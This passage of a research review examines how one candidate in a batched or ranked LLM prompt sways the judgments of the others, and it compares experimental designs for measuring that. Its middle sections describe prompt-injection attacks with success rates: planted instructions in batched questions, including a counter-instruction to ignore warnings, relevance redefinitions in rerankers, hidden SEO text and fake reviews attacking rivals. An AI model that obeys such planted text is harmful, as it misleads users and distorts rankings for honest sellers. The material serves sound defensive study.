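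These results resemble assimilation, but they don't contradict the contrast that Li and Ding found. An earlier score for the same answer looks like a second opinion on it, and even a careful human grader might give that some weight. The score of a neighbouring answer indicates, at most, how strict the grading has been so far.

### Why average accuracy can stay the same

The strongest case for batching comes from *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models labeled 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets in each prompt. The four tasks included deciding whether a tweet was relevant and which of six topics it was about. The researchers compared the models' labels with those of trained human coders.

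For six of the eight models, accuracy in batches of 100 was within 2 percentage points of the accuracy for single tweets, and the larger batches cost over 80% less. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even in batches of 1,000. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, partly because their output was often unusable. On the topic task, several models became more accurate as the batches grew. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together may help a model judge where one category ends and the next begins. If so, the other tweets influenced the labels and made them more accurate.

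Items in a batch can affect one another's labels even when accuracy stays the same, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model labels 100 tweets one at a time and gets 80 right. In a batch, 8 of the correct labels become wrong and 8 of the wrong ones become correct. Accuracy is still 80%, but 16 tweets have a different label.

Contrast could easily leave accuracy stable. If a tweet is more likely to be labelled "relevant" after an irrelevant one, the effect corrects some mistakes on relevant tweets and causes new mistakes on irrelevant ones. Most tweets may also be so clear that their neighbours can't change the label, so the average would mostly reflect easy cases. Stable accuracy may be enough for a researcher who only needs to know how many tweets are relevant, but it is less reassuring for a student whose grade depends on who came before them in the batch.

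Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order for every batch size. A tweet therefore had the same immediate predecessor in batches of 10, 25 and 100, except when it came first in its batch. With only one order, we cannot know whether a tweet would have received a different label after a different predecessor. Repeating that order many times would not help because, as Li and Ding point out, the averages would settle on values that depend on the order.

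A single shuffle could still reveal an average effect across many tweets if the labels of tweets that followed a "relevant" label were compared with the labels of those that followed an "irrelevant" one, much as Li and Ding did with acceptances and rejections. But overall accuracy does not show this difference.

*SEFORA* (2026), a study of feedback on student essays, relies on the same kind of evidence. A model rated how similar two feedback comments were, with 50 pairs of comments in each prompt. Its ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as when each prompt contained one pair. This supports only the conclusion that batching did not make the ratings noticeably worse on average, although the paper concludes more broadly that batching does not meaningfully change the model's judgements.

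Some researchers batch answers so that the model can compare them. Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Grade Like a Human*, argue that human graders remember the scores they have already given, which helps them grade fairly and consistently. They tested batches of 10 to 40 student answers on six questions from a university course on operating systems, and compared the scores with the average from three teaching assistants. Compared with a basic prompt without batching, the average error fell on two questions, from 4.3 to 3.6 points and from 7.4 to 3.1. It rose on the other four, and the largest increase was from 6.0 to 8.2 points. Each question had only 40 answers, and the batch size varied between questions, so it is hard to tell when batching helps.

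### Several questions about one item

"Batching" can also mean asking several questions about a single item. The prompt contains only one candidate, so the results don't show whether one candidate affects another. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), for example, an automatic grader grades each student separately but puts two to four related questions from that student's work in one prompt. This lets the model check later steps against the student's earlier choices.

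The main risk is a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this as a reason to judge each criterion in a separate call.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had language models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion in a rubric, using either one call per criterion or a single call for all of them. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, not against human verdicts. Using a single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to judge a criterion met, especially in the early and middle parts of the rubric. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

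The single call also made it harder to tell answers apart. When Qwen2.5-3B judged science answers from one model, the share of answer pairs with identical total scores rose from 26% to 64%. When Zhang and colleagues trained other models on the verdicts, those from the single call gave the better result in only 6 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had four OpenAI models score one business venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team and its finances. They asked about the criteria in ten separate prompts or all in one, and repeated each version 30 times. The average score differed significantly between the two versions in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and criterion. Most of the shifts were below 10 points, but GPT-4o's scores for the structure of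 the venture summary shifted by about 15 points.

The researchers then changed the order of the criteria in the joint prompt. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the new order significantly changed the scores on all ten criteria, by up to 12 points. For GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, it changed 9 of 20 scores, by at most about 6 points. All of these figures come from a single venture description, so the shifts could be much larger or smaller for another one.

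## Can one crafted candidate skew how the others are judged?

A seller who hides an instruction in one listing wants that listing to win, but the instruction can also change the order of the other listings and the score or answer each receives. Nearly all studies of manipulation measure only whether the crafted candidate rises. No study up to late 2026 appears to have altered a single candidate in a ranking and measured how the order of the others changed, although experiments on batched questions and news searches come close.

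### Why C's success says nothing about A and B

Suppose a model ranks the headphones A, B, C, and C's seller then adds a hidden instruction. Four of the possible results are:

| New ranking | Did the attack succeed? | Did A and B swap? |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | yes | no |
| C, B, A | yes | yes |
| A, B, C | no | no |
| B, A, C | no | yes |

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the crafted candidate wins. By this measure, the first two rows are the same result, although A and B swapped places in only one of them. The last row counts as a failed attack, even though C's new text moved A out of first place.

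The probabilities of A and B can also change relative to each other without the two swapping places. Suppose they were equal before the attack, and C's probability then rises to 0.90, leaving 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B. The log-odds of A over B have risen by ln(0.08/0.02) = 1.39 nats. In batch grading, C could also lower the scores of both A and B without changing their order.

Whether C's text can affect how the model judges A and B depends on the judging format. In pairwise judging, the prompt that compares A with B never contains C, so C can't affect that comparison. In setwise judging, if the model picks C first, the program removes C and the model then compares A and B without it, unless the program sorts all the candidates by their probabilities in the first call. In listwise judging and batch grading, C's text is in the prompt while the model judges A and B.

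In those formats, the attack may also affect how the model ranks A and B. If the model adopts a definition of relevance that only C meets, A and B fail it equally, and the model may order them by something else, such as their position. This is a guess based on how the attack works.

### One question that changes the answers to others

The most direct evidence that one item can change the results for others comes from question answering. In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, Yue and Yao (2025) put five questions into each prompt, as a company might do to save money when many users send questions at once. They added an instruction to one randomly chosen question. Half of the instructions were to add something to every answer, such as an advertisement or a link, and the other half were to change the model's reasoning or final answers.

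The questions were mathematical word problems and reading comprehension. Pairing each of 80 batches with 100 instructions produced the 8,000 test prompts in BatchSafeBench. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the planted instruction, as judged by GPT-4o. In the second column of results, the prompt also included an instruction to treat every question independently. In the third, the planted text included an instruction to ignore that warning.

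| Model | No warning | Warning | Warning and counter-instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 prompts only) | 96.8 | 85.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2 | 52.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 46.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.8 | 55.4 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.0 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 57.6 | 61.8 |

The changes in accuracy confirm that the instructions also affected questions that didn't contain them. On the mathematical problems, instructions to change the reasoning or answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.0% to 24.6%. Only one question in five contained an instruction, so accuracy could have fallen by at most 20 points if the other questions had been unaffected.

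Accuracy also dropped when the instruction only asked for extra text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 92.8% to 79.9%, and GPT-4o's on mathematics from 92.0% to 90.3%. The additional mistakes occurred when the model had to write an unrelated phrase before its answer. The instruction did not ask for these mistakes, but the drops are small enough that the altered questions alone could explain them.

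Planted instructions worked best in the first question of a batch, less well in the last, and worst in the middle. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate differed by up to 27 percentage points between the start and the middle. Yue and Yao suggest that models learn in training to expect important instructions at the start or end of a prompt. The causal mask may also contribute to the first question's advantage, because tokens in all later questions can use its text, but it would not explain why instructions work better in the last question than in the middle.

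Larger batches gave little protection. Increasing the batch from 5 to 10 questions lowered the attack's success rate by less than 1 point for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, and by 2 to 5 points for the other three models. One altered question could therefore affect about twice as many answers.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were better at rejecting offensive content than at stopping an instruction in one question from affecting the answers to others. When the planted instruction asked for a hateful statement in every answer, the attack's success rate fell to 30.9% for GPT-4o and 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but stayed at 95.1% for DeepSeek-R1.

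BatchSafeBench shows that text in one item can control what a model writes about others, but it doesn't test grading or ranking. The instructions in its test items also try to change every answer, whereas a seller may only want to raise one product's rank. The nearest equivalent in grading would be an essay that tells the grader to mark all the other essays down. Newer models have replaced all those in the table, and the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much the effect of a simple warning can vary between models.

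### Moving one passage to the top

Research on hidden instructions in ranking has focused on the crafted candidate. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested web search passages in pairs and in sets of four. Yin and colleagues later repeated and extended their work. Both teams added an instruction to a passage that the model had not ranked first, or that was less relevant than the others, and checked whether that passage now won.

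The table shows the replication's success rates, in percent, when the passage ends with either a direct instruction to choose it or a redefinition of relevance. It leaves out the direct instruction in listwise judging because Yin and colleagues corrected an error in the original wording, and the corrected version no longer matched the instruction in the other formats.

| Model | Pairwise, direct | Pairwise, redefinition | Setwise, direct | Setwise, redefinition | Listwise, redefinition |
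|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 71.0 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | no valid output |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, possibly because they follow instructions better, but there were clear exceptions. In pairwise judging, the redefinition succeeded 75.3% of the time with Qwen3-0.6B but only 3.3% of the time with Qwen3-1.7B. In a small test by Qian and colleagues with ten real web searches, the altered page rose 2 to 5 places with Llama-3-8B, depending on the ranking prompt, and only about 1 to 2 places with Llama-3-70B.

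Qian and colleagues concluded that it didn't matter whether the instruction came at the start or end of the passage. The replication found that placement often mattered in setwise judging, where putting the instruction at the end raised the success rate by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for many models. Pairwise results changed little with placement, except for Qwen3-32B, where the redefinition succeeded 95.4% of the time at the end of the passage and 57.9% at the start.

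Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, resisted almost all attacks in pairwise and setwise judging. In listwise judging it failed to produce a valid ranking even without an attack, so the 0% attack success rate there isn't evidence of resistance. Yin and colleagues suggest that its encoder, which reads the whole prompt without a causal mask, gives less weight to instructions near the end. But Flan-T5 is an older model with different training, and it was the only encoder-decoder family in the study, so the architecture may not be the reason. A model that resists such instructions may also still show ordinary set effects.

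### What the loss in ranking quality shows

Attacks can have a high success rate without making search results worse, because nDCG@10 doesn't change when a crafted passage overtakes another that is equally irrelevant. Yin and colleagues therefore ran a second test in a full search pipeline. BM25 supplied 100 passages for each query, and the models reranked them setwise, four at a time. Averaged over the models and attacks, nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295. In the worst case, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.729 to 0.074, far below the 0.506 that BM25 reached without reranking.

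This test can't show what one crafted candidate does, because the researchers added the instruction to every candidate that human assessors had judged irrelevant. Qian and colleagues did the same in their test of full rankings. Yin and colleagues point out that a real attacker would rarely control so many pages or know which ones the assessors had judged irrelevant.

If the top ten passages are all equally relevant and a single irrelevant, crafted passage jumps to first place, the others each move down one place and nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. With dozens of crafted passages, the whole top ten can become irrelevant and the score can fall to 0. In either case, you can't tell from the score whether the untouched passages kept their order.

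Which collection is affected more can depend on the measure. The attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia, a collection of short descriptions of people, places and things, but nDCG@10 fell further on the web search passages. For a small version of Flan-T5, placing the direct instruction at the start of the irrelevant passages raised nDCG@10 from 0.660 to 0.685. The added text may have made those passages look less relevant.

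### Ordinary-looking claims

A crafted candidate can skew how the others are judged without containing any instructions. In the hiring experiment with decoys, a weaker third applicant changed how the model compared the other two, although each profile contained only plausible qualifications.

False claims can be more effective than commands. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for the best restaurants, hotels or tours in a city. They saved the web pages each model found, edited one to promote a chosen business, and returned the pages to the model in the same order. An automated process had up to 20 attempts per trial to improve the edit.

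The chosen business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials, but never in 160 control runs with unaltered pages. When placed in the page's visible text, claims about the business's ranking succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions to the model succeeded in 2 of 12. The trials covered only four search requests, so the exact rates may not apply to other topics.

This experiment changed only one page, and each answer contained a ranked list, so the results could also show whether the other businesses that remained on the list changed order. But Caville and colleagues report only the rank of the business they promoted.

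Claims about rivals have a more obvious effect on untouched candidates. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a car hose that rose from tenth place to first after its listing gained a fake review that criticized competing products by name. Suppose C's listing contains a similar review that criticizes B but doesn't mention A. A model that treats the criticism as true might rank A, as well as C, above B. The study measures how often such attacks bring the promoted product into the top three, but not whether the named rivals fall further than the others.

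### One page that promotes another

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) came closer to measuring how a crafted candidate affects untouched ones. They created web pages for several fictional news providers and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search tool at the time, to summarize the most important news. One page contained hidden text that promoted a different provider and told the model to leave out the rest. They counted the attack as a success if Bing cited only the promoted provider.

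Hidden text promoting someone else's page succeeded in at most 25% of attempts, compared with 95 to 100% when sellers promoted products on their own pages. The two tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to promote someone else's page. When the hidden text targeted a single news story instead of a whole provider, success rates were similar to those for direct attacks. Perplexity, another AI search tool, was also more vulnerable than Bing to text on a different page.

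Neither the promoted provider's pages nor those of most of the providers that Bing left out had changed. Text on one page can therefore determine how a model chooses among others. In 80% of successful attempts, the answer didn't mention the page with the hidden text, so a user would have had no sign of where the preference came from.

As in BatchSafeBench, the text included an explicit request for the effect on other candidates. Neither experiment shows whether a seller who promotes only C also accidentally changes how the model compares A and B. The news experiment also measured which sources the answer cited, not a complete ranking, and the search tools have changed since 2024.

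### When several sellers try it at once

Nestaas and colleagues also gave Bing and Perplexity four competing listings and varied how many contained an attack. An honest seller could gain by adding an attack, no matter how many rivals had already done so. Yet all the sellers received fewer recommendations when attacks were common than when nobody attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off cooperating. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

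*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested milder changes, such as a more authoritative style or added statistics, on more than 1,900 product queries and general questions. Most methods had little effect on how early the model cited a document. A better position in the prompt helped much more. The average gain shrank as more sellers used the same method.

Some of that decline is unavoidable. If ten sellers all adopt a method and the model ranks all ten, their average gain must be zero, because one can rise only if another falls. The average gain also leaves out the effect on sellers who didn't change their text.

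*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) finds that unaltered pages lose visibility when competitors rewrite theirs. It measures visibility by how much of an AI-generated answer draws on a page and how early that material appears. Once 80% of pages had been rewritten, even those rewritten with a single standard method were less visible than unaltered pages had been before any rewriting. But two unaltered pages could lose visibility equally, so an average loss doesn't show a change in how they compare with each other.

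A survey of this research, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), recommends altering different shares of the documents, from none to all, and estimating the effects on altered and unaltered documents separately. Even then, an average for the unaltered documents could hide changes in their order. Detecting those changes would require a design that tracks individual pairs.

Competition also makes manipulation hard to discourage. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models manipulation by competing sellers as a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely. In this model, limiting how often attacks succeed does little to reduce the incentive to attack. The paper suggests making attacks more expensive and rewarding sellers for a good long-term reputation. These results are theoretical and depend on the assumed costs and benefits.

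### Screening candidates before ranking

Yue and Yao trained a simple classifier to detect whether a batch contains a planted instruction, using the model's last-layer vector for the prompt's last token. On the kinds of instruction seen in training, the classifier was right 98% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 94% for Qwen2.5-7B. On new instructions, accuracy was about 92 to 94%. A service could use such a classifier to flag suspicious batches, then process their questions one by one.

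The classifier needs access to the model's internal state, which users of commercial models usually don't have. The researchers tried it only on these two small models. Half of the test batches contained an attack, which would be unusual in practice. If only 1 batch in 1,000 did and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real attack.

Yu and colleagues screen each candidate separately. A language model rates the candidate's text on five forms of persuasion, including appeals to authority, claims of popularity and attacks on competitors. To help it recognize these attacks, the model is given the other candidates' names, but not their full texts. Two simpler checks test for unnatural text and exaggerated relevance.

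The researchers tested this system on 1,152 attacks on lists of products and web passages. It detected 89.6% of attacks that imitated a reasoned comparison and 96.2% of those that imitated customer reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. If such errors are independent, about 11% of lists with ten honest candidates would contain at least one false alarm, as would about 70% of lists with 100.

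For part of the test set, Yu and colleagues compared screening with paraphrasing every listing or cutting every listing to 500 characters:

| | Successful attacks blocked | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Shortening | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| Screening | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

The last column measures harm to untouched candidates, but the defence causes that harm, not the attack.

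Screening worked less well outside these conditions. It detected nearly all the attacks on product lists, but only 50% of the imitation reasoning and 77% of the imitation reviews in web passages. It also missed 119 of 120 texts that simply listed every possible use for a product, although such texts improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the candidates and did the screening, which may have made the attacks easier to recognize. TopCited.ai, with which one author is affiliated, uses the system commercially.

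Screening many documents in one prompt might bring back the problem that screening is meant to solve. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro found 18 of 30 planted errors in small batches of documents but only 4 of 144 in large ones. The paper attributes the difference to batch size, which is doubtful because the large batches contained 8 documents each and one of the small batches contained 7. The model found 15 of the 21 errors in that small batch. Differences between the documents or the testing sessions could explain the result better.

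When the program acts on a warning also matters. In the system from Yu and colleagues, the model first ranks all the candidates, and the program then moves the flagged ones to the bottom while the others keep their order. Yu and colleagues note that removing flagged candidates before the ranking would block the same attacks, which is true if the only concern is whether C reaches the top. But if C's text has changed the order of A and B, moving C to the bottom afterwards leaves that change in place, and only a ranking made without C's text can prevent it.

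## Which experimental designs isolate the influence of one candidate on another?

When the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another, statisticians call it interference. Here the units are candidates, and the treatment is what the experimenter does to one of them, such as adding a hidden instruction to C's listing. The score that a model gives to A can depend on five things:

score of A = f(A's text, A's position, the other texts, the order of the other texts, chance)

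To isolate the influence of C's text, an experiment must change that text, leave A's text alone, balance the positions and measure chance separately.

Many experiments assume no interference, so each unit has only two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. As *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) explains, unrestricted interference raises the number to 2^N, because every combination of treatments among the N units could give a different result. If three listings can each be honest or crafted, A has 8 possible scores. With 100 listings it has about 10^30, far too many to test. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) makes the problem manageable by distinguishing treatment from exposure. When C receives the instruction, A is exposed to it but not treated. The experimenter can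 then group combinations that should have the same effect on A, such as all those with one crafted candidate before it.

Ignoring interference can exaggerate an effect. Suppose listings A and B each get 50% of sales, and a better title raises A to 60% and lowers B to 40%. Comparing A with B gives a difference of 20 points, although A gained only 10. If B's seller copies the title, both may return to 50%. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) describes this error in experiments on online marketplaces. The error is worst among the top-ranked items because they compete for most of the buyers' attention.

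Shuffling the candidates does not by itself isolate one candidate's influence on another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticizes an earlier study of human decision-makers that tested for interference by shuffling the order of the cases. The share of treated cases stayed the same, so the test could not detect an effect of that share. Similarly, an experiment that always includes one crafted candidate among ten, and only shuffles them, can't show how the other nine would have compared without it.

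| Design | What changes | What stays the same | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A and B | their order | both texts | order and chance, unless calls are repeated |
| Use every order | the whole order | all texts | the effects of the other candidates' presence |
| Add or remove C | C's presence | texts of A and B | C's content, the number of candidates, prompt length and often positions |
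| Put neutral text in C's place | C's content | number of candidates, length and positions | C's effect and any effect of the neutral text |
| Add a copy of B | the number of copies | the information about A and B | duplication, prompt length and number of candidates |
| Use a fixed pool | the ranking model | all texts and their order | all influences within the pool |

### Swaps and permutations

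Swapping two candidates is the simplest test for an order effect. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four families of open models. In 55.4% of the pairs, the judge preferred a different answer after the two swapped places. Chance alone can't explain this. If a judge picks A with probability p in either order, two calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

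A reversal rate below 50% is harder to interpret. A judge that ignores order but picks A only 70% of the time would reverse its choice on 42% of pairs. Repeating the call in the same order shows how many of the reversals come from chance.

With more than two candidates, an experiment can test every order, but this takes 6 orders for three candidates, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten. Cyclic shifts, which repeatedly move the first candidate to the end, need only ten orders for ten candidates, and each candidate occupies every position once. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that averaging over these shifts removes only part of the order effect. On open models, shuffling the options changed 9.3% of answers with averaging and 18.6% with a single call.

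One reason may be that cyclic shifts balance positions but not relative order. The shifts of A, B, C are ABC, BCA and CAB, and A comes before B in two of the three. With ten candidates, a candidate that starts directly before another stays ahead of it in nine of the ten shifts. Adding the reverse of each order fixes this and requires only 20 orders for ten candidates.

### Adding or removing C

Adding C directly tests the effect of its presence, but it also makes the prompt longer and can move A and B. The surrounding program may change too. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied Laya, a small open model that gives every option a probability in one pass. The options were labels for support tickets and staff requests that another language model had written. Before turning its raw scores into probabilities, the released version of Laya divides them by a number that depends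 on the length of the list:

| Options in the list | Divisor | Log-odds for a raw score gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.05 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.76 | 1.14 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The log-odds between A and B would therefore almost double when the list grew from two options to six, even if the model's raw scores for A and B stayed the same. Khan and colleagues undid this step before comparing lists. They also nested the lists, so that each longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones, and every list included the correct label and the same wrong label.

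The gap between these two labels still grew whenever the list doubled, by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released version and by 0.80 to 2.07 in a version that the researchers had trained further. The second range looks much larger partly because it refers to raw scores, which that version always divides by 5 before turning them into probabilities. The log-odds between the final probabilities changed by only 0.16 to 0.41 nats.

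The researchers also asked the model to choose between each pair of labels separately. In 22 to 38% of the cases where the model chose a wrong label from the full list, the correct label had won all its pairwise comparisons. Those errors must come from the longer list, either from the combination of options or their order, but the comparison can't show which option was responsible.

### Putting neutral text in C's place

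Replacing C with neutral text of equal length keeps the number of candidates and their positions the same, but "neutral" and "equal length" both need to be defined carefully.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) used this kind of control for conversations, replacing a model's earlier replies with a neutral text that was either short or repeated until it had as many words as the original. The number of tokens could still differ, because words were counted by splitting the text at spaces. For a ranking prompt, it is better to match the number of tokens, since that determines the positions of the later candidates.

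The filler should be ordinary, visible text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reported that added length lowered performance even when the filler was blank space or was hidden from the model's attention. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) repeated the test with hidden filler and compared it with the same filler left visible. With 32,000 tokens of filler, accuracy was 96 to 99% when the filler was visible and 48 to 54% when it was hidden. Hiding text leaves a gap in the position numbers that did not occur in the model's training, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of length. On exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while visible neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

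These fillers are much longer than a product listing. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested a more realistic length by padding each item in a batch with irrelevant sentences, from about 136 tokens to 326. With the number of items held fixed, the success rate stayed roughly the same. When an experiment adds C, the additional candidate is therefore a bigger concern than the additional words.

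Text that looks neutral may still influence the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) showed judges pairs of texts from the same source with irrelevant labels attached. Three of the five judges shifted towards the side the label favoured by between 0.42 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 means the judge ignored the label.

The choice of placeholder also matters in listwise reranking. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) replaced the documents with placeholders to measure a reranker's preference for certain positions, then corrected its rankings accordingly. On four test collections, the correction helped with all four placeholders. On the fifth, the score rose from 54.6 to 57.6 with the sentence "This is a placeholder" but fell to 50.5 with a single space. The paper's conclusion that the correction is robust to the choice of placeholder does not hold for that collection. Testing several neutral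 texts would show how much a result depends on the choice of text.

### Copies and fixed pools

Adding an exact copy of B to the prompt introduces no new facts, so they can't explain a change in the odds between A and B. But a model might treat repetition as a sign of importance or spam, so the result applies only to duplicates. The Jev study ran a looser version of this test, with a paraphrase instead of an exact copy.

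Fixed-pool experiments compare how different models rank the same candidates, but they don't isolate the influence of one candidate on another. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, gave three language models the same eight news articles on each of 345 topics. They shuffled the articles once per topic and used that order for every model, so differences between the models' rankings could not come from the retriever or the input order. The average Kendall's tau between a model's ranking and BM25's ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.41 for GPT-5-mini.

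This design shows that the models rank differently, but not why. One model might be more sensitive to the order of the articles, and another to similar articles in the pool. To find out, the experimenter would have to reorder the pool or replace one article at a time.

### Removing the noise from a measured shift

Run-to-run noise can push a measured shift in either direction, so it cancels out in an average of signed shifts. It doesn't cancel out in the average size of a shift, which will be above zero even if C has no effect, because sizes can't be negative.

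Rajput and colleagues corrected for this by running every set of options twice. Let s be the true shift that C causes. The measured shift Δ also contains the error of the measurement with C, e_c, and the error of the measurement without C, e_2:

Δ = s + e_c − e_2

If the errors are independent and average zero, the expected square of the measured shift is

E[Δ²] = s² + v_c + v_2

where v_c and v_2 are the variances of the two errors. The noise therefore adds v_c + v_2. Its size can be estimated from the repeats. Let n_c be the difference between the two runs with C, and n_2 the difference between the two runs without it. The true value is the same in both runs, so only the errors remain, and each difference contains two of them:

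E[n_c²] = 2v_c and E[n_2²] = 2v_2

Half the sum of the squared differences is therefore, on average, exactly the amount that noise adds. Subtracting it gives the squared excess:

y = Δ² − (n_c² + n_2²) / 2

For a measured shift of 0.40 nats and repeat differences of 0.30 and 0.20:

- squared shift: 0.40² = 0.160
- noise: (0.30² + 0.20²) / 2 = (0.090 + 0.040) / 2 = 0.065
- squared excess: 0.160 − 0.065 = 0.095
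- corrected size: √0.095 = 0.31 nats

A single y is a rough estimate and can be negative, so one should average y over many items before taking the square root. The average should include the negative values, because dropping them would bring the upward bias back. The formula assumes that Δ comes from one run of each set. If Δ comes from the average of both runs, it contains half as much noise, so the last term must be divided by 4 instead of 2.

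Subtracting the ordinary size of a repeat difference from the size of the shift can suggest an effect where none exists. Rajput and colleagues found that this method gave a positive result on simulated data with no true shift, while the squared excess averaged zero. Such a false positive can occur when longer lists produce noisier answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.20 with C and 0.10 without it, the shift between the two sets has a standard deviation of 0.22, but the difference between two runs without C has a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the gap would look like an effect of C.

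Rounding causes another problem. Jev outputs probabilities in steps of 0.01, and a third of those in a pilot test were zero, which makes the log-odds undefined. The researchers therefore added 0.005 to both probabilities before dividing them. Even so, one rounding step makes a large difference when a probability is small. If B moves from 0.01 to 0.02, the log-odds change by 0.51 nats, but if it moves from 0.05 to 0.06, they change by only 0.17. This is a good reason to study pairs in which both candidates have at least 5%, as the researchers did.

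A hosted model can also change during an experiment. The researchers ran the calls for all conditions in random order and repeated the baseline at the end. The average log-odds differed by only 0.001 nats between the two baselines, so the shifts they attributed to the added options did not come from gradual change in the model.

### The same answer, with and without other answers in view

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* isolates the effect of surrounding text on a single score. A language model answered a factual question, read the views of six named people and answered again. A judge then rated the final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once with the answer on its own and once with the six views in the prompt. The answer was identical both times, so its quality could not explain a difference between the two ratings.

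The six people were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly divided. The researchers estimated a number, γ, for each judge. A positive γ means the judge gave higher ratings when shown correct views and lower ratings when shown wrong ones, and a negative γ means the reverse. The table shows the results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Judge | γ | 95% interval |
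|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | −0.23 to −0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.30 to −0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.36 to −0.30 |

γ is a shift in log-odds, so correct views almost doubled Mistral's odds of giving a higher rating (exp(0.64) = 1.9). The researchers fitted the two GPT models separately, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable with the others. Averaging the judges would have hidden much of the effect because they reacted in opposite directions.

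A judge can have a γ near zero even when the other answers influence its ratings. For example, if seeing them made the judge raise every rating by the same amount, the changes for correct and wrong views would cancel out. Qwen2.5-7B also had a clearly positive γ on two other sets of questions (+0.26 and +0.46).

The researchers then tested whether the ratings measured truthfulness at all, using answers they knew to be right or wrong. Without the correct answer in the prompt, the four open models gave right answers an average rating of 3.9 and wrong answers 2.3. With it, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. The models could therefore tell right from wrong only moderately well under the conditions of the main experiment. The shifts are real changes in the ratings, but we can't assume that ratings made without other answers in view are more accurate.

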